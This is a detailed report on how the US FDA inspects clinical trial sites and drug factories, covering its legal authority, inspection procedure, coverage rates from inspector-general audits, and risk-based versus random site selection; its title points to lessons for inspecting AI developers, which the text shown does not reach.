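# Advance notice and coverage in clinical trial inspections, and their lessons for inspecting AI developers

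## How the FDA inspects clinical trials and drug factories

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines may be sold in the country. It bases those decisions mostly on clinical trials, which drug companies arrange in hospitals and clinics around the world. In September 2023, 58 percent of the establishments registered with the FDA to make medicines for the US market were overseas, according to *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress.

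The FDA inspects clinical trials and drug factories under separate programmes. The Bioresearch Monitoring programme, or BIMO, covers trial sites, the companies behind the trials, ethics boards and animal laboratories. According to the FDA's current guidance, *Processes and Practices Applicable to Bioresearch Monitoring Inspections* (2025), BIMO's purposes are to assess the quality and integrity of the data that companies submit and to protect the people and animals in the studies. Hogan Lovells' *FDA BIMO inspection trends*, a law firm's review, reports over 1,000 BIMO inspections in fiscal year 2024, up from about 650 in 2021. The FDA pharmacologist Alfaro (2024), in *FDA’s Good Clinical Practice Compliance Review for NDAs and BLAs*, reports more than 1,500 a year (NDAs and BLAs are the two main kinds of application to sell a drug). The two presumably count different things.

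### Who does what in a trial

The sponsor, usually a drug company, starts and pays for a trial and submits its results to the FDA. It rarely treats anyone itself, and instead signs up hospitals, clinics and medical practices as trial sites. At each site, one person, the clinical investigator, is responsible for how the trial is run. According to FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of an older inspection manual, the clinical investigator directs the administration of the drug and makes sure that the site collects data as the regulations and the protocol (the trial's written plan) require. Sponsors hand much of their work, such as monitoring sites or managing data, to contract research organisations. An ethics board, which American law calls an institutional review board, must approve the protocol and the consent form before the site uses them.

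The FDA also calls its own inspectors "investigators", which is confusing. "Inspector" is the safer word for them.

Several people handle a blood pressure reading before it reaches the FDA. A nurse writes it in the patient's chart, and a coordinator copies it onto a case report form, which the site sends to the sponsor. The sponsor or its contract firm merges thousands of these forms into a dataset, analyses it and submits the result. If someone at the site miscopied or invented the reading, nothing in the number itself reveals it. An FDA statistician may notice that one site's results are unusually good, but cannot tell from the dataset whether the patient met the entry criteria, agreed to take part before the first test, or took the tablets. To check these things, somebody has to read the charts, which stay at the site.

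### One site inspection from assignment to close

When a company applies to sell a new drug, the Office of Scientific Investigations, part of the FDA's drug centre, picks the sites to visit (two or three per protocol on average, according to Alfaro). It then issues an assignment to the agency's field force, the Office of Inspections and Investigations. Under the older manual, an assignment names the clinical investigator, states the purpose of the visit, lists any specific concerns, and includes the protocol and sometimes a sampling plan. The FDA defines the sampling plan as instructions for how many participants' records to read and how to select them, so that the inspector has a high chance of finding any problem at the site.

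The inspector usually calls a few days before the visit. On arrival she shows her credentials and hands over Form FDA 482, the notice of inspection; abroad she shows only her credentials. From the opening meeting onward, she interviews staff, walks through the site and asks for records. *Clinical Investigator Inspection Readiness* (Anantha, 2024), an FDA training talk for the doctors who run trial sites, lists the main records: the protocol and its amendments, the ethics board's approvals, financial disclosures, signed consent forms, laboratory reports, and the accountability records that track each dose of the drug.

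The main part of the visit is what the FDA calls source data verification, in which the inspector compares the data the sponsor submitted with the original records at the site. FDA training slides list the items to compare as the primary endpoint (the measurement on which the trial's main result depends), adverse events, departures from the protocol and laboratory values. The inspector may also read medical records from before and after the trial. In an information sheet that it has since withdrawn, the FDA (2010) explained that earlier records can show whether the patient had the condition under study, and later ones can show whether the site followed the patient up and reported all the harms it should have.

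In an invented example, a trial of a blood pressure drug admits adults whose systolic pressure at screening is 150 or higher. Each takes one tablet a day for 84 days, and the primary endpoint is the fall in pressure by week 12. The inspector pulls the file of participant 014.

| Item | Data submitted to the FDA | Records at the site |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Signed 3 March | Consent form bears the date 5 March |
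| Pressure at screening, 3 March | 152 | Nurse's note: 142 |
| Pressure at week 12 | 136 | Nurse's note: 136 |
| Tablets | 90 dispensed, 6 returned | Drug log: 90 dispensed, 34 returned |
| Adverse events | None | Hospital chart: emergency visit after fainting, 20 April |

Nothing in the middle column looks wrong. An eligible patient took 84 tablets in 84 days, and her blood pressure fell by 16 points. The right-hand column describes a patient who was below the entry threshold, was screened two days before she consented, and took at most 56 of her 84 tablets. Her blood pressure fell by 6 points, and she fainted, which a reviewer of a blood pressure drug would want to know.

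None of this proves fraud, because a coordinator can misread 142 as 152. So the inspector copies both pages, asks who made each entry, and checks other participants' files. If the submitted screening values are ten points above the nurse's notes in many of them, misreading is no longer a good explanation.

The inspector found the discrepancy only because two records disagreed. If someone had also rewritten the nurse's note, the inspector would have needed another record that the site had not thought of or could not reach, such as the hospital's own chart or an audit trail (an electronic system's log of who changed each entry and when).

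Alfaro describes a real case in which such a trace was the key evidence. A doctor had to rate each patient on ten scales before a three-hour infusion of the trial drug, entering the scores into an electronic device during the examination. For two infusions that ended at 12:30 and 12:40, the device's time stamps showed that the ratings began at 12:45 and 12:52. The doctor said the examinations had taken place beforehand, and the clinical investigator said the doctor had entered the scores from memory. There was no paper copy, and the device had not malfunctioned. For some patients, the doctor had also logged in with a colleague's username, which was a further problem because the doctor was not supposed to have access to other data on the patients. Scores on paper would not have revealed either problem.

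### The list of observations, the reply and the classification

At the closing meeting, the inspector goes through her findings. If she has seen objectionable conditions, she issues Form FDA 483, a written list of observations. For participant 014, it might cite an ineligible patient, late consent, an inaccurate case history and an unreported adverse event. The form lists what the inspector considers possible deviations. Anantha stresses that they are not necessarily violations, because the FDA centre responsible for the product later decides whether each one broke a regulation and how it affected the data or the patients.

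The site does not have to reply. If it replies in writing within 15 business days, the FDA will generally consider the reply before deciding on further action. A good reply addresses each observation separately, says whether the site agrees and why, and states what the site has corrected, what it will do to prevent a repeat, and by when. Meanwhile, the inspector writes an establishment inspection report and proposes a classification. The centre considers the report, the evidence and the reply, then decides the final classification, which the FDA publishes.

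The FDA gives each inspection one of three classifications. "No action indicated" means that the inspector found nothing objectionable, or nothing significant enough to justify going further. "Voluntary action indicated" means that the inspector documented objectionable conditions that fall short of the threshold for regulatory action. "Official action indicated" (OAI) is the most serious and means that the centre recommends regulatory action, usually a letter. The mildest is an untitled letter, followed by a warning letter. The most serious letter opens proceedings to bar the clinical investigator from receiving experimental drugs. In its 2010 sheet, the FDA reserved that step for repeated or deliberate violations and false reports. Hartmann and Oestreich (2026), in *Trends In FDA FY 2025 Warning Letters*, counted 135 inspection-based warning letters to drug and biologics makers and researchers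 in fiscal 2025, 16 of which followed BIMO inspections.

Anantha gives two examples of OAI. At one site, children received roughly ten times the protocol's maximum daily dose. The clinical investigator cut the dose, confirmed that nobody had been harmed, and pointed out that the sponsor had supplied no electronic dose calculator. The FDA still could not tell from the investigator's reply whether the new procedures would prevent a repeat, and asked for more documents. At the other site, a rater carried out physical examinations and saw patients' vital signs, although the rater was not supposed to know anything that might reveal which patients were on the drug.

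Alfaro's late ratings, by contrast, were classified as "voluntary action indicated", although her office doubted the data enough to recommend a sensitivity analysis, a recalculation that tests whether the trial's result depends on the suspect figures. The classification therefore reflects the regulatory response. It is at best a rough guide to how far a site's data can be trusted, so anyone who counts only OAI results will miss cases like this one.

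An inspection also has effects beyond its classification. The Office of Scientific Investigations passes serious findings to the drug's reviewers while the inspection is still under way, and it may decide to inspect more sites or the sponsor.

### The legal power to inspect

The FDA's authority for these inspections comes from section 704 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (21 U.S.C. 374). Under section 704(a)(1), FDA officers may enter places where people make, process, pack or hold drugs and other products. They must enter at reasonable times and first present credentials and a written notice. The inspector hands over this notice on arrival, and the paragraph does not require the agency to give any earlier warning.

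A hospital ward fits poorly among the factories and warehouses listed in that paragraph. For access to trial records, the FDA also relied on its own regulations, which require clinical investigators to let inspectors see and copy the records. In December 2022, Congress added paragraph 704(a)(5), which deals directly with research and allows the FDA to enter sites and facilities to check that studies are accurate, reliable and in compliance with the law. Inspectors may examine all records and other information related to a study, including its conduct, its results, their analysis and the protection of participants. Sponsors, their contractors, ethics boards and anyone else who conducts a covered study must give inspectors access to this information.

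The law requires an inspected body to let the FDA copy records and to give it access to any electronic information system the body uses to hold, process, analyse or transfer them. Inspectors must also be allowed to examine the equipment, written procedures and conditions that produced the information. A site therefore cannot comply by printing out a table while keeping the database closed. According to the FDA's *Processes and Practices Applicable to Bioresearch Monitoring Inspections; Guidance for Industry; Availability* (2025), commenters on the agency's 2024 draft guidance raised access to electronic databases, among other subjects. The agency clarified its practice in the final text.

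The FDA must inspect at reasonable times, within reasonable limits and in a reasonable manner, and the existing protections for trade secrets and confidential commercial information still apply. Under the U.S. Code, the paragraph is a clarification and must not be read to imply that the FDA lacked this authority before 29 December 2022.

Section 704(a)(4) lets the FDA demand records from research sites and factories before an inspection or in place of one, provided it describes the records it wants and gives a reason. The FDA uses this power for some of its remote assessments, in which no inspector visits.

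### Factory inspections

Manufacturing inspections check whether a factory can consistently make a drug properly. The standard is "good manufacturing practice", the FDA's rules for production and quality control. GAO distinguishes three main types of manufacturing inspection.

A preapproval inspection comes before the FDA approves a new brand-name or generic drug. Inspectors verify that the manufacturing data in the application are authentic and that the factory can make the product as promised. The agency may skip the visit if the factory has already passed an inspection for a similar or more complex product and there is no new concern. Surveillance inspections are routine checks on factories whose drugs are already on sale. They cover the systems behind many products, such as materials, production, packaging and laboratory controls. For-cause inspections follow up a specific problem raised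 by a complaint, a report of a defective product, a manufacturer's own admission or an earlier FDA action.

The word "surveillance" means different things in BIMO and factory inspections. Anantha counts visits for a pending application among BIMO's "routine/surveillance" inspections. For factories, a visit for a pending application is called a preapproval inspection, and a "surveillance" inspection covers drugs already on the market.

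Both programmes draw on section 704 and use Form 483, but the FDA runs them separately. The FDA's *Office of Inspections and Investigations (OII) Organization Chart* (2024) shows one inspectorate for bioresearch monitoring and another for human and animal drugs. Factories have their own inspectors: a general pool in the United States, a US-based group that specialises in foreign visits, and staff in the FDA's offices in India and China. The advice on answering a Form 483 also comes in separate documents for the two programmes, according to *FDA drafts guidance on best practices for responding to inspection observations*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

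Factory and trial inspections differ most in their lists of places to inspect. For factories, the drug centre compiles a catalogue of more than 4,000 establishments and ranks them by risk for surveillance. *The Food and Drug Administration's Oversight of Clinical Trials* (2007), a report by the Office of Inspector General at HHS, the FDA's parent department, found that the FDA kept no registry of trials and so could not identify all ongoing trials or their sites.

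Inspectors also examine different things in the two programmes. A factory inspector can watch a production line running and check the condition of the equipment. A BIMO inspector at a trial site mostly reads records of past treatment, often from a trial that has ended. With time to prepare, a factory can clean, repair or stop a line, whereas a clinic can do little except tidy or falsify its records. Findings about one programme therefore do not necessarily apply to the other. The share of trial sites that the FDA inspects does not show what share of factories it inspects, and the results of unannounced factory inspections are only indirect evidence of what inspectors would find if they arrived at a clinic without warning.

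## What share of trial sites is inspected

Coverage is the share of all units open to inspection that inspectors visit in a given period. For clinical trials, the FDA can supply an approximate number of visits, but it could not supply the number of sites when auditors from the HHS Office of Inspector General asked for it. The auditors therefore used a different substitute in each report. *FDA Oversight of Clinical Investigators* (2000) counted doctors. The 2007 report on trial oversight estimated the number of sites from a public registry. *Challenges to FDA's Ability to Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials* (2010) counted the sites whose data supported one year's approvals.

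| Report | Period | Inspections or people inspected | Total | Share | What the total counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Fiscal 1999 | 468 people | Nearly 14,000 | 3.3% | Clinical investigators who signed agreements in fiscal 1998 |
| 2007 | Fiscal 2000–2005 | 2,856 inspections | About 350,000 | 0.8% | Estimated sites in trials for which sponsors filed applications in those years |
| 2010 | Approvals of fiscal 2008 | 147 inspections | 11,944 | 1.2% | Sites in the trials behind those approvals |
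| 2010, domestic | Same | 102 inspections | 5,459 | 1.9% | Same, United States only |
| 2010, foreign | Same | 45 inspections | 6,485 | 0.7% | Same, all other countries |

These figures do not form a trend. The drop from 3.3 to 0.8 percent comes largely from dividing by the number of sites instead of doctors, and the latest figure covers drugs the FDA approved in fiscal 2008.

### What the auditors divided by

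Before joining a trial, a clinical investigator signs an agreement to follow the regulations. The FDA received more than 21,000 of these agreements in fiscal 1998, from nearly 14,000 people in over 60 countries. The following year its inspectors made 497 visits to 468 people, equal to about 3 percent of the previous year's signers, according to figures from the HHS Office of Inspector General. Comparing different years matters little, because the number of inspections had been fairly stable since falling from a peak of 627 in fiscal 1996. A bigger problem is that some people who sign an agreement never contribute data to an application, and the FDA could not tell the Inspector General's office how many had contributed. If only half of the 14,000 had, the share inspected would double to almost 7 percent.

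For its 2007 report, the HHS Office of Inspector General wanted to count sites, so it had to compile the total number itself. The number of visits was also hard to establish, because the FDA kept six databases of BIMO inspections and none was complete. The report gives 2,856 site visits in its text and 2,855 in its table. Some of these visits were to contract research organisations or sponsors' monitors, which are not trial sites in the ordinary sense.

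The FDA knew how many applications to begin testing it had received, but not how many sites each one covered. A sponsor must file an application before it tries an unapproved drug or device on people in the United States, and sponsors filed 15,268 in the six years. To estimate the number of sites per application, the auditors used the National Institutes of Health's public registry of clinical trials, which usually gives their locations. They drew a random sample of 150 trials, divided among the three phases of testing, and discarded 25 duplicates, 16 trials that listed no sites and two that had been terminated. The remaining 107 had a weighted average of 23 sites each. Multiplying 15,268 by 23 gives about 351,000 sites, of which 2,855 is 0.8 percent. The auditors rounded this to 1 percent.

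The registry thus supplied only the average number of sites per trial. The auditors put the margin of error at eight sites either way, so the true average could be between 15 and 31, and coverage between 1.2 and 0.6 percent. That margin accounts only for sampling error. At the time, the registry covered trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases and left out most others, including device studies, although almost a third of the inspections were for the FDA's device centre. The calculation also treats each application as a single trial, so the total number of sites is too low if many applications covered several trials, and too high if many were for small studies at one hospital.

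A list kept by the FDA's drug centre provides a rough check on this result. It names the clinical investigators whom sponsors include in their applications, and the HHS Office of Inspector General found 382,491 of them for 1998 to 2008, or about 35,000 a year. The drug centre's share of the site visits in 2000–2005 was about 224 a year, or 0.6 percent of that number. The list has its own faults, since the same doctor may appear more than once and a listed doctor may not have enrolled anyone. Still, two quite different totals both put coverage near one in a hundred, and the data probably do not allow a more precise estimate.

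The 2010 figure is the most reliable because the auditors could count actual sites. They started with the 129 applications with clinical data that the FDA had approved in fiscal 2008. For new products, they included the pivotal trials, which are the main basis for approval. For changes to existing products, such as a new use, they included every trial the sponsor had submitted. After removing duplicates and 27 trials with incomplete information, they had 193 trials with 11,944 sites and almost 300,000 participants.

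This figure covers only successful applications from a single year, so it leaves out bad inspections that contributed to an application's failure. The auditors did not verify the FDA's list of inspections. When an inspector checked several trials during one visit, the auditors counted each trial separately, so 147 is somewhat higher than the number of visits.

### Domestic and foreign sites

Of the 121 applications with enough information to tell, 97 (80 percent) contained data from foreign sites, and ten contained only foreign data. Foreign sites made up 54 percent of all sites and enrolled 78 percent of all participants, though a single Swedish trial with almost 83,000 participants inflates the participant figure. In the drug applications alone, 57 percent of participants were abroad.

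The FDA inspected sites in 20 of the 72 countries involved. The other 52 countries had 16 percent of the sites and 21 percent of the participants. Peru enrolled 13,628 people, the fourth-most of any country, but no FDA inspector went there for any of these applications.

The FDA inspected 1.9 percent of domestic trial sites and 0.7 percent of foreign ones, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General, which makes a domestic site about 2.7 times as likely to be inspected. The press reported that it was 16 times more likely, and the Inspector General's report itself describes the 16 as a comparison of domestic and foreign sites. But that figure is an odds ratio (15.87, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 9.69 to 25.99) from a logistic regression, a statistical model of yes-or-no outcomes.

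Each of the model's 1,632 rows represented one country in one trial within one application, and the outcome was whether the FDA had inspected anyone there. All of a trial's American sites therefore shared one row, and its Belgian sites, however few, shared another. A row that covers many sites is more likely to include an inspection.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can exaggerate a difference. Ten trials each have 50 sites in the United States and ten sites in each of five other countries. The FDA inspects one American site in each of four trials and one foreign site in each of two trials.

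| Way of counting | United States | Abroad | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sites inspected | 4 of 500 (0.8%) | 2 of 500 (0.4%) | 2 |
| Share of country rows with an inspection | 4 of 10 (40%) | 2 of 50 (4%) | 10 |
| Odds of an inspection in a country row | 4 to 6 | 2 to 48 | 16 |

The same six inspections give a ratio of 2, 10 or 16, depending on the method. The first method is the right one for estimating how much more likely an inspection was at an average American site than at an average foreign one. For the real data, it gives 2.7. The regression also adjusted for the type of application, but not for the number of participants at each site, because the auditors did not have those figures.

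A budget official told the auditors that an inspection cost about $40,000 in fiscal 2008, roughly the same at home and abroad, so cost does not explain the gap. FDA officials mentioned other obstacles, such as visas and translators. Inspectors generally had one week for a foreign inspection, including travel, and could not easily stay longer if they found something serious. Cost does limit overall coverage, however. At $40,000 each, the 147 inspections come to about $6 million, while inspecting 10 percent of the sites would have cost about $48 million.

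### The missing list of trials

In the 2000s, the FDA had no complete list of clinical trials from which to draw a sample (a sampling frame). It had parts of one, including the applications to begin testing and the names of the clinical investigators in them. The HHS Office of Inspector General pointed out in 2007 that without a full register, the agency could not calculate what share of trials it was inspecting or assign inspections to trials it had not identified.

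*Clinical Research*, GAO's March 2024 report on the BIMO programme, found that the FDA still generally identified whom to inspect through applications to market drugs. A list of sites drawn from those applications is useful for deciding on an approval, but it arrives late. The data checks that make up much of BIMO's routine work usually took place two or three years after a trial had ended, according to the 2007 report. Inspectors who work only from marketing applications will also miss any trial that a sponsor abandons or never submits.

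The FDA remained unaware of some foreign trials for even longer. A sponsor that tests a drug entirely outside the United States does not need the FDA's permission to begin, and may submit the results later. Several FDA reviewers told the HHS Office of Inspector General that sponsors were increasingly running such early trials abroad. The agency could not say how many, because it would learn of them only when sponsors submitted their applications. Early trials often give a barely tested drug to healthy volunteers, who do not need it as a treatment.

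The FDA could not always tell from an application where the trial had taken place. For the 2010 report, the agency could not provide detailed trial data for 29 of the 129 applications, including eight paper applications that it could not find. Sponsors generally sent their study reports as PDF files, with site locations and enrolment in no consistent place, and reviewers often had to ask sponsors several times for data they could analyse.

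In 2007 the inspector general recommended a database of all clinical trials, and the FDA agreed. In 2010 the inspector general again recommended an internal trial database, and the FDA again agreed. At that time the FDA was testing a computer tool for selecting sites, which it described as a partial solution.

The FDA had no complete list of ethics boards either, so the HHS Office of Inspector General used a list of 3,579 boards from the HHS office that oversees federally funded research. The FDA averaged 214 board inspections a year, equal to about 6 percent of the boards on that list. The true share was probably lower, because the list left out boards that oversaw only privately funded trials. One board inspection can cover many trials, but the number of board inspections fell every year after 2002.

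### Inspections and inspectors since 2010

Trial inspections have since risen, fallen and apparently recovered. They reached a record in 2017 and then declined, partly because of the pandemic and partly because of a shortage of inspectors, as RAPS reported in *GAO report recommends FDA evaluate how it recruits, retains BIMO investigators*. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA inspections in hospitals on decline due to shortages*, the number halved during the pandemic. The same article adds that from fiscal 2018 to July 2023 the FDA failed to complete about 30 percent of one common type of inspection within the requested time. Several of the staff whom the auditors interviewed for the 2000 report stressed that nobody could use findings that came after the approval decision.

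GAO put the BIMO workforce at about 100 inspectors. The 2007 report had counted about 200 with special training and recent experience, but most of them also inspected other things, so the workforce has not necessarily halved. Government Executive (2024) reported that the FDA had raised pay and was offering to repay up to $60,000 of student loans, but attrition remained high. The agency also had fewer authorised posts, because its funding had stagnated while salaries rose. A new recruit can take years to train before inspecting alone, so hiring does little to increase coverage at first. GAO recommended that the FDA find out whether its incentives were working, and HHS agreed.

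Besides complaining about pay, inspectors told GAO that they were frustrated when the drug centre overrode the classifications they had recommended, according to Citeline's *US FDA's Bioresearch Monitoring Program Should Evaluate Hiring And Retention Strategies*. The centre was already doing this in 2000–2005, when it changed the classification of 133 of the 195 inspections for which the field office had recommended "official action indicated", the most serious result.

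Hogan Lovells' counts for 2021 and fiscal 2024 suggest a recovery, but they cover all BIMO inspections, not only site visits. The inspector general counted 4,642 BIMO inspections in 2000–2005, excluding those of laboratories, and about 62 percent were site visits. If that proportion still held, about 600 of the roughly 1,000 inspections in fiscal 2024 would have been site visits, but the mix may well have changed.

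None of these newer counts includes the number of sites, so we can't calculate a coverage rate from them. The familiar 1 percent figure describes the 2000s. The numbers of inspections and sites may both have changed in the more than fifteen years since, so coverage today could be higher or lower. Someone could find out by repeating the 2010 exercise on a recent year's approvals, counting the sites in the pivotal trials and matching them to the inspections.

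### Factories

The ratio of inspections to sites is much easier to calculate for drug factories, because the FDA keeps a catalogue of them. In fiscal 2019 the catalogue listed about 4,200 establishments and the agency carried out about 1,700 inspections, according to GAO, a ratio of about 40 percent. In fiscal 2023 the FDA carried out 1,065 inspections, 621 abroad and 444 at home, and the catalogue listed more than 4,000 establishments, so the ratio had dropped to about a quarter. The FDA partly attributed the decline to a shortage of inspectors (see the section on India and China).

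Inspectors sometimes visit the same factory twice in a year, so the share of factories inspected is somewhat lower than these ratios.

Over several years, the gap in coverage between factories and trial sites is even wider than the 25- or 40-fold difference suggests. A factory stays in the catalogue for as long as it supplies the American market, and if inspectors miss it this year, they may come in a later year. A trial site exists, for the FDA's purposes, only as part of one trial. The factory ratios are for a single year, whereas the 1.2 percent in the 2010 report is the share of sites that the FDA inspected at all for the application in question.

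The catalogue also shows the FDA which factories it is leaving out. For trial sites, the agency could see this only within each application.

### Coverage by application

The FDA does not regard the percentage of sites inspected as the right measure. In its reply to the 2007 report, it argued for choosing inspections by risk and against committing to a fixed percentage of trials. It also called its review of the protocol, before a trial begins, the most important step in protecting participants. On this view, the purpose of an inspection is to help the agency decide whether it can rely on the data in an application, and inspecting the largest and most influential sites is enough for that.

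The numbers in the 2010 report partly support this. Although no law required it to, the FDA inspected trial sites for almost all applications for new products, but it inspected only about 1 percent of the sites in those applications. Inspectors also favoured larger sites. The HHS Office of Inspector General grouped the sites in each application by country. For new products, the FDA had inspected at least one site in 39 of the 151 groups (26 percent) where sites averaged seven or more participants, but in only 19 of the 224 groups (8 percent) where they averaged fewer.

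A hypothetical trial shows how much this helps. Suppose 100 sites enrol 800 participants, which is about average for the drug trials in the 2010 report, and the FDA inspects three sites with 30 participants each. Those sites are 3 percent of the total but treated 11 percent of the participants, though inspectors often read only some of the files at a site. Staff told the auditors in 2000 that they ideally wanted to cover half of the participants but were not doing so. An FDA official said for the 2010 report that trials were spreading over more sites with fewer participants at each, so that the same three visits would cover a shrinking share of participants.

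The case for choosing by risk is weaker for sites with a known record. In its 2000 report, the HHS Office of Inspector General identified 47 clinical investigators who had signed up for new trials after receiving a warning or a more serious letter. The FDA had reinspected 17 percent of them, about eight people. Some of the others may never have submitted any data, and the FDA said finding out would be very difficult and time-consuming. The device centre's records for 2000–2005 show 36 follow-up inspections for 1,048 inspections that had found violations, although many of those violations were minor. An agency that aims its few inspections at the riskiest places would be expected to return to these investigators more often. The figures are old, but they are the most direct test in the three reports of the FDA's defence that it chooses by risk.

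The defence also concerns the quality of data more than the safety of participants. A small site adds little to a trial's result, so inspectors can reasonably skip it when checking the result, but its patients face the same risks as patients elsewhere. In 2000, some FDA staff were uneasy that inspectors never visited small sites. Three quarters of BIMO inspections in 2000–2005 were surveillance inspections, which mostly looked at trials that were already over, when it was too late to help any patients a site had neglected.

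### Remote reviews and other regulators' inspections

The FDA can also check on a site remotely by demanding records. This avoids travel and visas, saves much of the inspector's time, and could give some scrutiny to sites that would otherwise get none.

The scrutiny a remote review provides depends on what the site sends. In the invented case of participant 014 in the previous section, a remote reviewer could have caught the false blood pressure reading by asking for the nurse's note, and the missing tablets by asking for the drug log. The fainting episode was in a hospital chart, so a reviewer who did not know about the emergency visit would have had to ask for the patient's complete hospital records and trust that the site had sent them all. An inspector on the premises can follow up a stray remark by a nurse or ask to see the next file on the shelf. Citeline reported that BIMO inspectors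 told GAO they preferred on-site inspections to remote assessments. The inspectors have an interest in the matter, but they have also used both methods.

The FDA relied on remote assessments of manufacturers during the pandemic, when it had paused most inspections. Once travel resumed, it used them less, and it told GAO that it would largely keep them for more targeted purposes. This suggests that the agency did not see them as a cheap way to inspect every manufacturer. Remote reviews of trial sites are also better counted separately from inspections, because combining the two would raise the coverage rate by weakening the standard for counting a site as covered.

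Inspections by other countries' regulators may add more coverage. For factories, the FDA accepts European regulators' reports in place of its own visits, and since 2020 it has also recognised those regulators' inspections in countries such as China and India. For trials, it had only just agreed to share inspection plans and results with the European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, when the 2010 report came out. Western Europe had 60 percent of the foreign sites in that report, so the 0.7 percent may understate the share of foreign sites that any regulator had inspected. Elsewhere, national regulators sometimes inspected trials, but they had no duty to share their findings with the FDA.

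## How sites are chosen and what a small sample can detect

The FDA visits about one site in a hundred, so it has to choose well, and its drug centre also has to choose quickly. The centre aims to select sites for inspection within 45 days of receiving a standard application for a brand-name drug, and to finish the review, including inspections, within ten months of filing. For a priority application, it has 30 days and six months. A single application can name hundreds of clinical investigators, and officials told GAO that going through them used to take so long that the agency missed its inspection deadlines.

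### How the drug centre ranks sites

The centre now uses the Clinical Investigator Site Selection Tool (CISST) to rank the investigators in an application on 23 risk attributes. These include enrolment, the efficacy outcome, severe adverse events, deaths and complaints, according to GAO. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Refines Inspection Process*, a trade press report of a talk by the FDA's Jean Mulinde, adds irregular or outlying data, inspection history, the investigator's experience, the country, and differences between the treatment arms.

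Some of these attributes measure how much a site affects the trial's result, and others measure how suspicious the site looks. A site with 40 patients affects the result more than a site with four, whether or not anyone there has done anything wrong. If the drug also worked far better at that site than elsewhere, the trial might fail without the site's data, so a reviewer will want to know that the data are real. Unusually few adverse events can also be a warning, because the staff may not have been recording them.

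The tool needs comparable data from every site, but sponsors used to send site data in whatever format they liked. In *Standardized Format for Electronic Submission of NDA and BLA Content* (2024), FDA asks for a table of all the sites in the main trials, listings of each patient's data by site, and a dataset summarising each site's characteristics and results. The agency announced this guidance in the Federal Register (2024) on 9 December 2024, and the format becomes compulsory in December 2026, 24 months after the guidance was issued. Officials estimated for GAO that sponsors of 65 to 85 percent of original brand-name applications were already using it.

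According to FDA slides, the Office of Scientific Investigations chooses sites with the medical reviewers and statisticians, and CISST assists them. They generally pick three to five clinical investigators per application. They usually ask for inspections when the drug is a new molecule or when the sponsor wants approval for a new dose, population or use. Major departures from the protocol, serious adverse events, and signs that someone learned which patients were on the drug can also prompt a request.

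The FDA also chooses sites for sensible reasons that have nothing to do with how likely they are to have broken the rules. About two thirds of the investigators in applications with standardised data were abroad, yet most inspections were in the United States. FDA officials told GAO this was because American sites show how a drug performs alongside the other care American patients receive, and because domestic visits use less of the inspectors' time.

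The device centre has piloted a more explicitly statistical tool, BLISS. It runs a separate test on each variable, such as a site's size or its number of serious adverse events, and combines the results into a ranking, according to RAPS's *FDA Pilots New Site Selection Process*. The FDA was then validating it on simulated data and had applied it to some real device trials.

However, outlying data can mislead. *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring* concludes that such methods are effective at finding centres with fraud or other anomalies. It also describes a centre in the ESPS2 trial that looked atypical because its patients were older and had longer medical histories. They later reported more severe bleeding and had more abnormal neurological examinations. An inspector sent to that centre might have found accurate records of unusually sick people.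 Someone who invents readings close to the trial average, on the other hand, will not stand out.

There is little public evidence on whether a high CISST rank predicts a violation. The results of routine inspections provide a hint, since the FDA chooses these sites by risk. *A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes* (McGuire, Sellers and Muldowney, 2025), written by FDA staff, covers 2,836 inspections that supported drug applications between 2017 and 2023. It reports that 81.2 percent ended in "no action indicated", 18.5 percent in "voluntary action indicated", and only nine inspections, or 0.3 percent, in "official action indicated" (OAI).

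Those nine cases fit several explanations. Serious violations may be rare, the tool may be selecting the wrong sites, inspectors may be missing violations, or the centre may be classifying them leniently. Targeted inspections alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because they provide no group of ordinary sites for comparison.

### Complaints as a guide

Inspectors find more serious violations at sites chosen because of complaints than at sites chosen routinely. The drug centre receives 600 to 800 referrals a year about possible misconduct or noncompliance, mostly reports that ethics boards are required to make. Staff judge whether each referral is credible and give priority to suspected falsification, harm to participants and studies of vulnerable people.

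*An FDA Analysis of Inspected Entities After Receiving Official Action Indicated Letters* (Jung, Swann and colleagues, 2021) covers 2,248 inspections for which the FDA's drug centre sent letters between October 2010 and September 2015. Of these, 104 led to Official Action Indicated (OAI) letters. The 1,803 inspections for marketing applications produced 24 of the OAI letters, a rate of 1.3 percent. For-cause inspections produced the other 80. At most 445 inspections were for cause, so their OAI rate was at least 18 percent, more than 13 times as high.

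This doesn't mean that a complaint makes a violation 13 times as likely, because for-cause inspectors know what they are looking for and may look at several trials at once. McGuire and colleagues add that for-cause inspections, unlike routine ones, are normally not preannounced. Part of the difference may therefore come from the lack of notice, which the next section discusses.

Complaints also come more readily from some places than others. Of the 104 OAI letters in the study by Jung and colleagues, 99 went to recipients in the United States and five to recipients abroad, although 29 percent of the inspections were foreign. In the routine inspections of 2017–2023, foreign sites did slightly worse than domestic ones (four OAI results in 827 inspections, against five in 2,009), but the numbers are tiny. The earlier imbalance probably arose because the FDA hears more complaints about American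 doctors. An agency that relies on complaints will miss problems at a site where nobody knows how to complain or dares to.

### What random selection adds

Targeted inspections should find more violations per visit if the risk attributes are related to misconduct. Their results cannot be used to estimate how common violations are across all sites, because the inspected sites differ from the others by design.

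McGuire and colleagues found that inspectors issued a Form 483, the written list of observations, in 23.5 percent of routine inspections in 2017 and 10.4 percent in 2023. They suggest that electronic records and better monitoring may have helped sites catch their own errors. That is plausible, but the mix of inspections also changed over those years, with more for priority applications and, during the pandemic, fewer abroad. If the FDA had chosen even a small part of its sample at random throughout, it could have distinguished changes at the sites from changes in what it chose to inspect.

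Random selection also reaches sites that rank low for targeted inspection. A small clinic with ordinary results and no complaints has almost no chance of a targeted visit, and its staff can probably work that out because the FDA publishes a good deal about the factors it considers. In a random draw, the clinic has the same chance as every other site.

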